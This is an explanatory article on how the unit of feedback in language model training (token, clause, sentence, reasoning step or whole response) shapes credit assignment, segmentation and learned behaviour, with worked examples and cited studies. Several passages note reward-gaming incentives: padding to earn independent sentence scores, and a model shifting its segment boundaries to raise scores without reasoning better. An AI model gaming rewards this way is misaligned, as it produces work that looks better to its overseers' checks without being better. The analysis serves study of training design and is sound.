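# How the unit of feedback (token, clause, sentence, step or whole response) changes what a language model learns

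## What a unit of feedback is

A unit of feedback is the stretch of text that one judgement or score applies to when developers train a language model. It can be a piece of a word, a clause, a sentence, one step of a calculation or the whole answer. Developers use this feedback on models that have already learned to predict text, to make the models' answers more accurate, more useful or less harmful.

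The unit matters because of the way these models write. A language model picks one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and starts again. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

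P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

To act on a complaint about a paragraph, such as too much waffle or inaccurate dates, training has to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely in the places where they occur. It has no separate control for concision or accuracy. Deciding which tokens change because of a score is called credit assignment.

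An example will help with the terms. Suppose someone asks for the Eiffel Tower's material, opening date and original purpose, and a model answers:

The Eiffel Tower is made of wrought iron and opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it as the entrance to a world's fair. It was probably the tallest structure in the world at the time.

One clause is false because the tower opened in 1889. The word "probably" is unnecessary because nobody disputes that the tower was the tallest structure of its day, and the last sentence is filler.

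| Unit | Meaning | In this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The word or word-piece that a model produces at each step of generation | "iron", or perhaps the "99" in "1899" |
| Clause | A part of a sentence with its own verb | "it opened in 1899" |
| Sentence | A stretch that ends in a full stop or its equivalent | There are four |
| Reasoning step | One stage of a worked solution, which a line break, a tag or another rule marks off | None; a calculation would have some |
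| Claim | A single checkable statement that a person or program extracts from a response | "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower", one of two claims in the second sentence |
| Response | Everything the model writes for one prompt | All four sentences |

Segment is the general word for any such stretch when a method treats it as one unit, whatever its size.

### How feedback becomes training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual form, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number, the score. Its prediction of which of two responses a person would prefer depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes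 new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-expected responses more likely. The advantage of a response, or of a single token, is how much better it is than expected.

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model optimized too hard for its score can produce high-scoring text that reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift as a KL divergence, which expresses how far two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient sets the penalty's strength. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, apply this penalty at every token, even in their comparison runs with one score per response. Ordinary RLHF can therefore combine a score for the whole response with a penalty for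 each token.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In its original form, the unit of judgement is the complete response. Liu and colleagues call this "sentence-level" preference in their DPO survey, though other researchers use that term only for individual sentences.

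For mathematics and code, where answers are often checkable, outcome supervision gives the whole response one reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision scores each reasoning step, usually with a process reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a step label can mean either that the step is correct on its own or that it makes a right final answer more likely. A true but useless step is correct in the first sense but may not be in the second. The labels in two datasets can therefore measure different properties even when the unit is the same.

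Critique training uses written comments instead of a numerical score or alongside one. Some reward models write a critique first and derive a score from it. In other methods, a model uses the comment to revise its answer and then trains on the revision. A comment has no fixed unit, since it can be about one word or the order of the whole argument.

### Three places where granularity enters

"Sentence-level feedback" can mean that somebody judged each sentence, that each sentence receives a reward, or that the algorithm treats each sentence as one unit when it computes the update.

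In Wu and colleagues' work on long answers, people judged segments of text, single tokens received the rewards, and training adjusted the probability of every token. Annotators judged sub-sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, sentences for false or unverifiable facts, and whole responses for missing information. Reward models trained on these judgements then scored new text, and each score went to the last token of its segment, so the penalty for a false sentence usually falls on its full stop. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then computed an advantage for every token, using another model that estimates how much reward is still to come.

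In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to score each phrase of a response, using preference labels on whole responses. They start a new phrase wherever the next token is hard to predict. A response's score is the average of its phrase scores, and training raises that average for preferred responses and lowers it for rejected ones. During reinforcement learning, they split each phrase's score evenly over its tokens, so each token in a four-token phrase with a score of 0.8 gets 0.2.

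People in this set-up judge whole responses, not individual phrases. A phrase earns a high score because similar phrases appear in responses that people preferred, so the phrase scores are guesses that fit the response labels. They may be good guesses, but they are weaker evidence about a phrase than a person's judgment of it would be. The same caution applies to outcome reward models. In the common form that Lambert describes, these models output a probability at every token, but their training only copies the label for the final answer onto each token.

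The gap is widest for long outputs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many turns, calls it a "granularity mismatch" because the feedback is a single final result but the update applies to every token. Bridging it means dividing the result among the actions, then dividing each action's share among its tokens. Many methods skip both steps and give every token the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this crude but workable for shorter outputs. On hard competition mathematics, however, one right-or-wrong verdict may cover 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. In a failed agent run, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

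The training update also has a unit, which can differ from the unit of reward. Training algorithms often reuse responses that a slightly older copy of the model wrote, and correct for this by comparing how likely the text is under the new copy and the old one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that rates each response against others to the same prompt, makes this correction for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the reward applies to the whole response, and argues that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The paper's method, GSPO, makes one correction per response. Judgement and reward are the same in both methods, but in the paper's runs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model learned more with GSPO from the same amount of computing.

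The principle is not strict, because Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant that keeps the single correction but lets each token have its own advantage. *HISPO* (2026) raises the concern that GSPO's unit is too large, since it treats a long chain of reasoning as one block, and proposes segments of intermediate size.

### The Eiffel Tower answer at each unit

A single low score, or a loss to a rival answer, indicates that something in the answer was worse than usual but not which part. A method that gives every token the same advantage therefore makes "wrought iron" less likely along with "1899". Over many examples this effect partly averages out, since "wrought iron" will also appear in answers that do well. If the rival answer had the right date and the same closing sentence, the comparison provides almost no information about the filler. If an automatic checker looks only for the building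 material, the answer passes, and the false date, the hedge and the filler all become more likely.

A judge marking each sentence for accuracy would label the four sentences false, true, true and nothing to check. This narrows the error down to the twelve words of the first sentence, but the true half of that sentence is marked false too. The judge would miss the hedge because the sentence containing it is true, and catching it would take a criterion other than accuracy. The last sentence's score depends on the rule for sentences without factual content. A rule that counts them as correct rewards the model for writing more of them.

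Splitting the sentence at the comma removes the mark from the part about wrought iron and puts all of it on "it opened in 1899". Splitting by clause doesn't change the marks on the hedge or the filler, because each is in a sentence with only one clause.

Breaking the answer into claims gives five statements, four true and one false. This isolates the date very well but works poorly for the rest. The list of claims may well omit the word "probably", and the filler sentence contributes no claim.

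Feedback on tokens can mark only the word "probably". It could also mark only the wrong digits in the date, provided the tokenizer makes them a separate token. Yin and colleagues doubt that such small pieces are suitable for judging, because the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 includes fragments like "Brit" and "redd", and what a fragment contributes depends on the tokens that come after it. Filler poses a related problem, because no single token in the last sentence is wrong. The whole sentence is unnecessary, so the blame belongs, if anywhere, at the point where the model began it instead of stopping.

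An omission can't be tied to a particular clause or token. If the answer had left out the world's fair, there would have been nothing to mark, and Wu and colleagues let annotators record missing information only for the whole response. Their annotators also had trouble marking small units consistently. When two of them marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

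### Behaviour or speed?

The unit of feedback may affect only how fast a model learns. If the segment scores add up to exactly the score that the whole response would have received, the best possible response is the same at every unit, and smaller units only reduce the guesswork about which parts of the response deserve credit.

Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic text comes close to this case. They scored each sentence by how much it changed a toxicity detector's score, and these changes sum to the score of the full text, up to a constant. Toxicity fell in fewer training steps with sentence rewards than with a single reward for the full text, and it ended lower on the test prompts (0.081 against 0.130). Since training stopped after a limited number of steps, the lower final toxicity may also be due to faster learning.

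Smaller units do not always speed up learning. *ProCredit* (2026), a study of agents, compares rewarding each turn for progress with spreading the same reward over the turn's tokens, which adds no information. Task completion was 8.3 points higher with turn-level credit for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.6 points higher for one with 9 billion. At 35 billion, the two methods performed equally well.

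The incentives change when the segment scores no longer add up to the same total. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the Eiffel Tower answer, with its five claims, gets 0.8. Correcting the false date or deleting it raises the reward to 1.0. If the reward is instead one point for each true claim minus one for each false claim, the answer gets 3, deleting the date gives 4, and correcting it gives 5. Both rules use the claim as the unit, but only the second rewards correcting the date more than deleting it.

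Moving from feedback on whole responses to feedback on sentences or claims usually brings a new rule of this kind, and often a new judge and a new way of normalising the scores. If a model trained on the smaller unit then hedges more, pads more, leaves more out or makes its mistakes in different places, those other changes may be mostly responsible, rather than the unit. The effect of the unit can only be isolated by holding the rule, the judge and the normalisation fixed. The question is then whether the unit changes what a model ends up doing or only how soon it gets there.

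## How the boundaries are drawn

To score a clause or a reasoning step, a person or program first needs a rule for where it starts and ends. *TRACES* (2026), which sorts the existing definitions of a reasoning step, finds no consensus among researchers, though splitting text at delimiters such as blank lines seems to be the most common practice.

Suppose a model has to price three cinema tickets, two of them for children, and writes this:

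> A ticket costs £4.50, so three tickets cost £13.50.
>
> Wait, children pay half price. Two of the three are for children, so the total is £6.75.

The right total is £9.00. Only two of the tickets are half price, and the model has halved all three. Here is the passage under four simple rules, with a slash at each cut:

| Rule | Segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 2 | A ticket costs £4.50, so three tickets cost £13.50. / Wait, children pay half price. Two of the three are for children, so the total is £6.75. |
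| Sentences | 3 | A ticket costs £4.50, so three tickets cost £13.50. / Wait, children pay half price. / Two of the three are for children, so the total is £6.75. |
| Commas and sentence ends | 6 | A ticket costs £4.50, / so three tickets cost £13.50. / Wait, / children pay half price. / Two of the three are for children, / so the total is £6.75. |
| Every eight words | 4 | A ticket costs £4.50, so three tickets cost / £13.50. Wait, children pay half price. Two of / the three are for children, so the total / is £6.75. |

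The line-break rule puts the wrong total in the same segment as two true statements, so a low score for the error also counts against the useful correction about children's prices. The sentence rule separates that correction from the error but leaves one true statement in the same segment as the error. Splitting at commas isolates the error completely but also creates a segment containing only "Wait," which nobody could call right or wrong. The eight-word rule separates both sums from their results, so a judge would have to rate "so three tickets cost" without knowing what they cost.

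### Rules that use only the text

A sentence splitter takes raw text and returns a list of sentences. The simplest kind cuts at every full stop, so it would split £4.50 in two. Requiring a space after the full stop fixes that but still splits "Dr. Smith". Wu and colleagues used spaCy, a software library for processing language, to find sentences, then cut each sentence at its commas and semicolons to get clauses. This is only a rough way to find clauses, because it breaks up lists such as "red, white and blue" and misses clauses joined only by "and".

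Line breaks work well as step boundaries in mathematics, where models tend to put each stage of a solution on its own line. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning about images, starts a new step at every line break or sentence end. One of its sample steps reads "Substituting these into the formula for the average value, we get:" and stops at the colon. The formula was presumably on the next line, so it would count as a different step.

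Some developers train the model to write "Step 1:" and "Step 2:", which makes its response easy to divide into steps. Yoon and colleagues could not do this because they started reinforcement learning directly, without the earlier round of training on examples that teaches such a format. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, add that the markers are unreliable unless the model has learned to write one at every stage. Developers can also ask the model to wrap each step in tags. *TRACES* argues that this lengthens the output and invites mistakes, since models have not been trained to divide up their own reasoning.

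*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts the text at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which often begin a new step. Several of these words can occur in one sentence, so the method needs further rules to avoid cutting too often or leaving incomplete sentences. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls keyword rules anthropomorphic because a word that signals a new thought to a human reader may not be a good place to divide credit.

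Splitting text at fixed lengths requires no assumptions about its style, but it can cut a sentence in the middle. The usual fix is to let the boundary move. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step runs until it reaches a set number of tokens and then continues to the next line break.

When an agent calls outside tools, the log of its run marks the boundaries by recording which tokens the model wrote and which came from a tool. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) treats the model's last uninterrupted stretch of text as the summary and everything the model wrote before that as the tool segment. This split is exact and takes no extra work, but it is coarse because all the tool calls, good and bad, fall in one segment.

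### Cuts where the model is uncertain

Many recent methods look at the model's next-token probabilities instead of its punctuation. The entropy of these probabilities, each written p, measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is close to zero when one token is nearly certain. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and about 1.6 when five are. The idea is that text inside a step is predictable, while the start of a new step could go several ways. In the ticket passage, the word "is" is easy to predict after "the total". After the first line, the model could have stopped, checked its sum or turned to the children's discount, so "Wait" is a plausible place for a cut. Reading the passage can't confirm this, because the entropies depend on the model that wrote it.

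The methods that share this idea still produce quite different segments:

- *GEAR* (2026), which trains agents, ends a segment when the entropy at a token passes 1.5. Hesitant responses therefore get more segments than confident ones.
- Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, cut at a fixed percentage of tokens, those with the highest entropy in the response. The number of segments grows with length.
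- Ding and colleagues take the five highest peaks that are at least ten tokens apart, however long the response is. A response at their limit of 2,048 tokens has at most six segments, which average 340 tokens or more.
- Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, first mark the high-entropy tokens and then place the boundaries so that each segment contains about the same number of them.
- Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, ignore entropy and cut wherever the token that the model actually drew had a low probability. An unlikely draw at an otherwise predictable point also starts a segment.

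Cutting wherever entropy is high typically fails on synonyms. If a model is equally likely to write "big", "large" or "huge", entropy is high, but the sentence continues the same way whichever word it picks. *RREDCoT* therefore starts from line breaks and merges neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) instead starts from the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, keeps only transition words such as "thus" or "first", and then moves each cut to a sentence boundary.

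*GEAR* also tried smoothing entropy by averaging it over eight tokens before comparing it with the same cutoff, and performance fell. The paper's explanation is that a change of direction often depends on one or two tokens, so averaging flattens the entropy peak and the boundary comes late.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that uncertain tokens mark turning points. During training, a second model estimates the chance that the response will end in a correct answer. Large jumps in this estimate occur more often than average at the highest-entropy tokens, and the association strengthens as training continues. However, the study does not check the estimated jumps against how often the model actually succeeds from each point.

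### Claim extraction

A claim extractor is a language model that reads a response and returns a list of statements to check. From the ticket passage it might return five: a ticket costs £4.50, three full-price tickets cost £13.50, children pay half price, two of the tickets are for children, and the total is £6.75. The list leaves out "Wait" and both uses of "so", along with the reasoning that connects the statements. The extractor has also reworded the text, so a method that rewards or penalises particular tokens has to trace each claim back to the words it came from.

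Extractors differ in what they count as a claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three commonly used extractors. FActScore, designed for biographies, breaks text into single facts. SAFE also rewrites vague references and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

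### How reproducible boundaries are

A line-break or fixed-length rule gives the same segments every time on the same text. An entropy rule does so only while the model stays the same, and reinforcement learning changes the model with every update. Ding and colleagues argue that this change is harmless, citing earlier work in which entropy rose during training at the high-entropy tokens and hardly changed at the others. Switching models is a bigger problem, because a cutoff that suits one model may not suit a more or less confident one.

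Claim extraction can give different results on the same text. In a study that reproduces five methods for training models to be more factual, Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The differences may be small, because long answers in the study typically yielded 25 to 30 claims and one difference is enough to make two lists unequal. If each claim had a 97% chance of coming out the same way, a list of 27 would match only 44% of the time. A second check gives clearer evidence of error. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims at all, though a reward that counts claims would have included them.

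People have trouble with boundaries too. Wu and colleagues' annotators, who seldom highlighted exactly the same words, agreed much more often on whether a given segment contained an error:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does this clause contain irrelevance, repetition or incoherence? | 83% of clauses |
| Does this sentence contain a false or unverifiable fact? | 92% of sentences |
| Is information missing from the response? | 85% of responses |

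These raw percentages overstate agreement on rare labels. Only 24% of the highlighted errors were factual, and two annotators who seldom highlight factual errors will agree on most sentences by chance.

Wu and colleagues chose the clause and the sentence as their units because annotators gave consistent answers at those sizes, which may not match the natural size of an error. They also discarded highlights of irrelevance, repetition or incoherence shorter than five words, because most carried little information or came from very strict annotators. If an annotator had highlighted only the unnecessary "probably" in the Eiffel Tower answer as irrelevant, the highlight would not have affected the reward model.

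### Whether better boundaries improve training

The cleanest tests change only the segment boundaries and keep the training method the same. *GRPO-VPS* suits such tests because it scores each segment with a simple measurement. At each boundary, Wang and colleagues append the correct final answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over a segment, that segment scores 0.2, and the method adds a multiple of that score to the usual advantage for the whole response.

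One experiment varied the segment size by allowing two, four or more high-entropy tokens in each segment. For the same training time, segments with four gave the best accuracy on the MATH problem set. Segments with two located progress more precisely, but they needed so many more measurements that training slowed down. The best size in this test therefore depends partly on how long each measurement takes, and it could change with faster hardware.

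Wang and colleagues then replaced the entropy cuts with six segments of equal length. The model learned more slowly, ended up less accurate and wrote longer responses. The entropy rule used fewer than six segments, so its advantage did not come from dividing the text more finely. The published curves have no numerical values, but the effect on accuracy was probably modest, because even with entropy cuts the full method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.6 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one with 7 billion.

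*PRPO* has far more dramatic results. Ding and colleagues score each segment with a process reward model and combine that score with the result for the whole response. They compared three ways of placing the same number of cuts, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 500 test problems from MATH:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (four worked examples in the prompt) | 49.8% |
| GRPO, no segments | 61.2% |
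| PRPO, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| PRPO, equal segments | 29.8% |
| PRPO, cuts at random positions | 2.4% |

Cutting responses into equal or random segments left the model much worse than it was before training. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score is wrong for part of the segment. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO gained 11 points even though it gives a single score to the entire response, which mixes correct and incorrect reasoning even more.

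It seems more likely that the process reward model gives poor or erratic scores to text that breaks off mid-sentence, and that training on these scores then fails. The method is fragile. When Ding and colleagues trained a larger model on process scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. A variant that kept the entropy cuts but normalised the scores differently reached 64.0% and then fell to almost zero after the sixth pass through the data. The 62-point gap between entropy and random cuts is better evidence of how easily this set-up collapses than of how much a good boundary usually helps.

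Gong and colleagues' results are less informative about where to cut. Their method, which cuts at low-probability tokens, averaged 41.0% on four sets of competition problems, against 38.9% for the best PPO run that estimated credit token by token. This is evidence for using segments, but it doesn't show where to place them. They also prove that longer segments tighten the bound on one source of error in their credit estimates. The proof assumes segments of equal length, so it supports making fewer cuts but isn't evidence for cutting at low-probability tokens.

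A well-designed text rule can do about as well as a much more expensive one. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) compares three rules on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Rule | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 58.7 | 19 hours |
| Line breaks and transition words, with limits on length | 61.3 | 19 hours |
| Cuts chosen by a language model | 61.6 | 35 hours |

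The test has 30 problems, so even the gap between the best and worst rules is less than one problem. Changing the boundaries also can't make up for poor scores. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried process rewards on sentences, lines and tagged steps, with three sizes of model and two datasets, and none helped. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of designing a meaningful reward for each step.

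### Rigid cuts and learned boundaries

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, argue that fixed rules for dividing responses into steps can make a reward model penalise valid work. If a step is cut at an awkward point, the model scores a fragment that looks wrong, although the complete step would have been fine. They consider programming the hardest case. A line that opens a loop makes little sense without the lines inside it, so scoring every line adds noise. Scoring only whole functions avoids this but loses most of the detail that step-level feedback is supposed to provide.

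The survey proposes letting models learn where steps end, for example by training them to produce a special boundary token. It also suggests scoring at several scales at once, with small rewards for correct syntax in a line and larger ones for the logic of a block. The survey does not test either proposal.

The closest evidence is mixed. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, having a language model choose the boundaries gave almost no improvement over splitting at line breaks and transition words, but that was in mathematics, where such simple rules work best. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides both mathematics and code where the model has low confidence in the next word. The resulting process reward model matched or beat the best existing ones at picking the best of several answers, and cost over 30% less to build than open-source alternatives. This is encouraging for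 code, but *AdaptiveStep* takes its boundaries from the model's existing probabilities and does not train the model to place them. Training it to do so would address the complaint in *TRACES* that models have never learned to place boundaries. But a model learning from segment scores could then raise them by moving its boundaries, without reasoning any better.

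## How a segment's score reaches the tokens

A segment's score has no effect on the model until the training algorithm turns it into a number for each token. Most algorithms do this with a policy gradient, "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. For each token in a sampled response, the algorithm finds the small change to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely in that position. It multiplies this change by the token's advantage and adds up the results:

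change in parameters ∝ Σ (advantage of token t) × ∇ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

The ∇ term is the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the model in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "1899" less likely makes its alternatives more likely, but the update doesn't identify "1889" as the right one.

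A token can't affect anything before it, so its advantage is the reward from that token onwards minus the expected reward from that point. In PPO, a separate model called the critic estimates this expected reward.

### One penalty in three places

Take a response with three sentences of four tokens each. The second sentence is false and costs one point, and the others score zero. To keep the sums simple, suppose the critic always expects zero. The tokens then get these advantages:

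| Where the penalty goes | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the response | −1 each | −1 each | −1 each |
| Last token of sentence 2 | −1 each | −1 each | 0 each |
| Split evenly over sentence 2 | −1 each | −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 | 0 each |

When each sentence is scored separately, an error in the second sentence no longer counts against the third, but it still counts against the first, because the penalty comes after it. Once the critic has learned how often a false sentence follows such an opening, this misplaced penalty averages out over many samples, but it still adds noise to each update.

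Splitting a penalty evenly across a segment can also lead training to encourage the token that caused it. Suppose the last token of the second sentence is the wrong date. It caused the whole penalty but gets only a quarter of it, because the rest went to earlier tokens. If the false date also set up a later sentence worth half a point, its advantage would be −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, so training would encourage it even though the response lost half a point overall. Putting the whole penalty on the segment's last token avoids this. Yin and colleagues split their phrase scores evenly, so their method has the same flaw.

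PPO usually makes later events count for less. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, the advantage is a weighted sum of surprises:

advantage of token t = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ(t+2) + …

Each surprise δ is the reward at one token plus γ times the critic's new expectation, minus its previous expectation. The discount γ makes distant rewards worth less, and λ reduces the weight of distant surprises. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the response's first token gets an advantage of −0.70 from a penalty at the end of the second sentence, or −0.57 if the penalty comes at the end of the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a final score has almost no direct effect on the opening tokens and can influence them only through the critic's expectations. GRPO has no critic and gives every token the same advantage, as in the table's first row.

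### When smaller units leave the goal unchanged

Suppose a reward model scores the text so far. It gives the prompt alone 0.5, and the score moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first, second and third sentences. If each sentence earns the change it makes, the payments are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.2. Writing F(k) for the score after k sentences, they add up to:

[F(1) − F(0)] + [F(2) − F(1)] + [F(3) − F(2)] = F(3) − F(0) = 0.1

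The intermediate scores cancel in this telescoping sum. F(0) is the same for every response to the prompt, so complete responses keep their ranking and the best policy does not change.

With γ and λ both equal to 1, the average update doesn't change either. A token in the second sentence now gets credit for F(3) − F(1) = −0.1 instead of F(3) = 0.6. The difference, F(1), depends only on text that the model had already written, so it is the same whichever token comes next. Subtracting it has no effect on average, because the probabilities of the possible tokens always sum to one and the resulting updates cancel. Only the variation around the average changes, shrinking if scores of partial text predict the final score well and possibly growing if they don't. With a perfect critic, the variation wouldn't change either, since the critic would already have subtracted everything predictable. Wu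 and colleagues' sentence reward for toxic text is a telescoping reward of this kind.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a more general result about potential-based reward shaping. This method gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step. The best policy stays the same whatever the potentials are. The sentence rewards above are the case where γ is 1, the potential is the score of the text so far, and the potential drops to zero once the response has ended. They also proved the converse, that any other bonus that depends on situations and actions can change the best policy in some environment.

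The guarantee fails if each sentence gets an independent score. Three harmless sentences scored at 0.2 each add up to 0.6, and a fourth raises the total to 0.8 without improving the answer. Taking the mean or minimum of the scores instead of the sum changes this incentive to add sentences but introduces other incentives.

Discounting also stops rewards for score changes from cancelling out. Suppose the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls back to 0.5. Without discounting, the rewards of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel. With a discount factor of 0.9 per sentence, the second reward counts as only −0.36, so the model gains 0.04 by adding something good and then spoiling it. The 1999 formula prevents this by multiplying the new score by the discount factor, γ, before subtracting the old score. The total is then −0.095, the same as if the score had stayed at 0.5 throughout.

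If the reward model is imperfect, telescoping still preserves the goal of maximizing F(3), including any mistakes in that score. Errors in an intermediate score cancel if the same number is added in one segment's reward and subtracted in the next. They don't cancel if the judge gives the first sentence 0.7 on one call and 0.6 on the next, or if one model scores partial text and another scores the finished response. With λ below 1 and an inaccurate critic, even consistent errors can distort the updates.

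### Whether step rewards are easier to learn from

Telescoping shows that step rewards can keep the goal the same, but not how much data they save. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain assumptions they save little. They start from a fixed set of runs, each with only its total reward, and fit a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. For runs of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times:

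H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ (not the δ used for surprises above) is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage term C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes an action in a given situation more often than the data did.

The proof that matching totals is enough for this relies on different runs passing through the same situation. Many beginnings then combine with many endings, so if a model overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, the errors can cancel in one combination but show up in another. The proof also depends on coverage. If a new policy doubles the probability of each of 20 steps, the complete run becomes about a million times more likely, and many earlier bounds depended on that factor. In the same example, C can stay at 2 if situations recur regardless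 of earlier choices.

Language models don't fit this picture well. When each token is an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so two responses that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that C then essentially becomes the factor for the complete run. Outcome feedback is still no worse in this respect, but only because the standard guarantees for step feedback are now just as weak. "Little" can also mean a large amount in practice. Under the bound, runs with ten times as many steps can require a thousand times as much data, and the paper leaves open whether the bound's dependence on H can be removed.

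The equivalence theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Step feedback then reveals only how a known total is divided among the steps. But a teacher who finds a mistake in a solution with the right answer adds information that the outcome doesn't contain, so the theorem doesn't imply that such labels are redundant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses this kind of labelling, in which a learner trains a checker of reasoning from a correctness label on every step or from the final answer alone.

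When the learner collects its own data, whether outcome feedback works about as well as step feedback depends on the problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two are nearly equivalent when a coverage condition holds. However, they also constructed a family of two-step problems where outcome feedback is far worse. In these problems, if the reward function has d dimensions, reaching a given accuracy takes about d² runs with step rewards but exponentially many in d with outcome rewards.

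Both kinds of feedback can also come from the same outcomes. A common method estimates, at each step, the chance that the solution will end correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that paying each step its advantage, which for text is the change in this chance, preserves the best policy. Paying the chance itself may not. Take two solutions that both start from a chance of 0.4:

| Chance after each step | Final answer | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
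|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | Right | 1.7 | +0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | Wrong | 1.8 | −0.4 |

Using the chances as rewards ranks the wrong solution first. In the paper's counterexample, the policy that maximizes this reward scores at least a third of a point below the best policy.

### Dividing by length

Algorithms such as GRPO sample a group of G responses to the same prompt and then average their tokens' contributions to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Ignoring the correction for older samples, the two common averages of the objective are:

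- Response averaging (GRPO): (1/G) × Σ over responses of [(1/length) × Σ over tokens of advantage × log P]
- Token averaging (DAPO): (1/total tokens in the group) × Σ over all tokens of advantage × log P

Suppose a group has two right answers, with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, with −1. Their lengths total 2,000 tokens.

| Response | Per token, response averaging | Per token, token averaging | Whole response, response averaging | Whole response, token averaging |
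|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.0005 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.0005 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.0005 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Response averaging divides by length, so if one wrong answer is twice as long as another, each of its tokens gets half the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. This bias may explain part of the growth in response length during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of more advanced reasoning. The paper also found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, some of which predate GRPO.

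The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides every response's loss by the same constant. It also stops dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which had given extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard. With these changes, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not drop. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that score also reflects other parts of the training recipe, including the choice of prompt and training questions.

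*DAPO* (2025) instead averages over all tokens in the group. Sullivan and Koller (*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, 2026) report that DAPO's developers found training more stable this way, and that token averaging has since become standard in common software.

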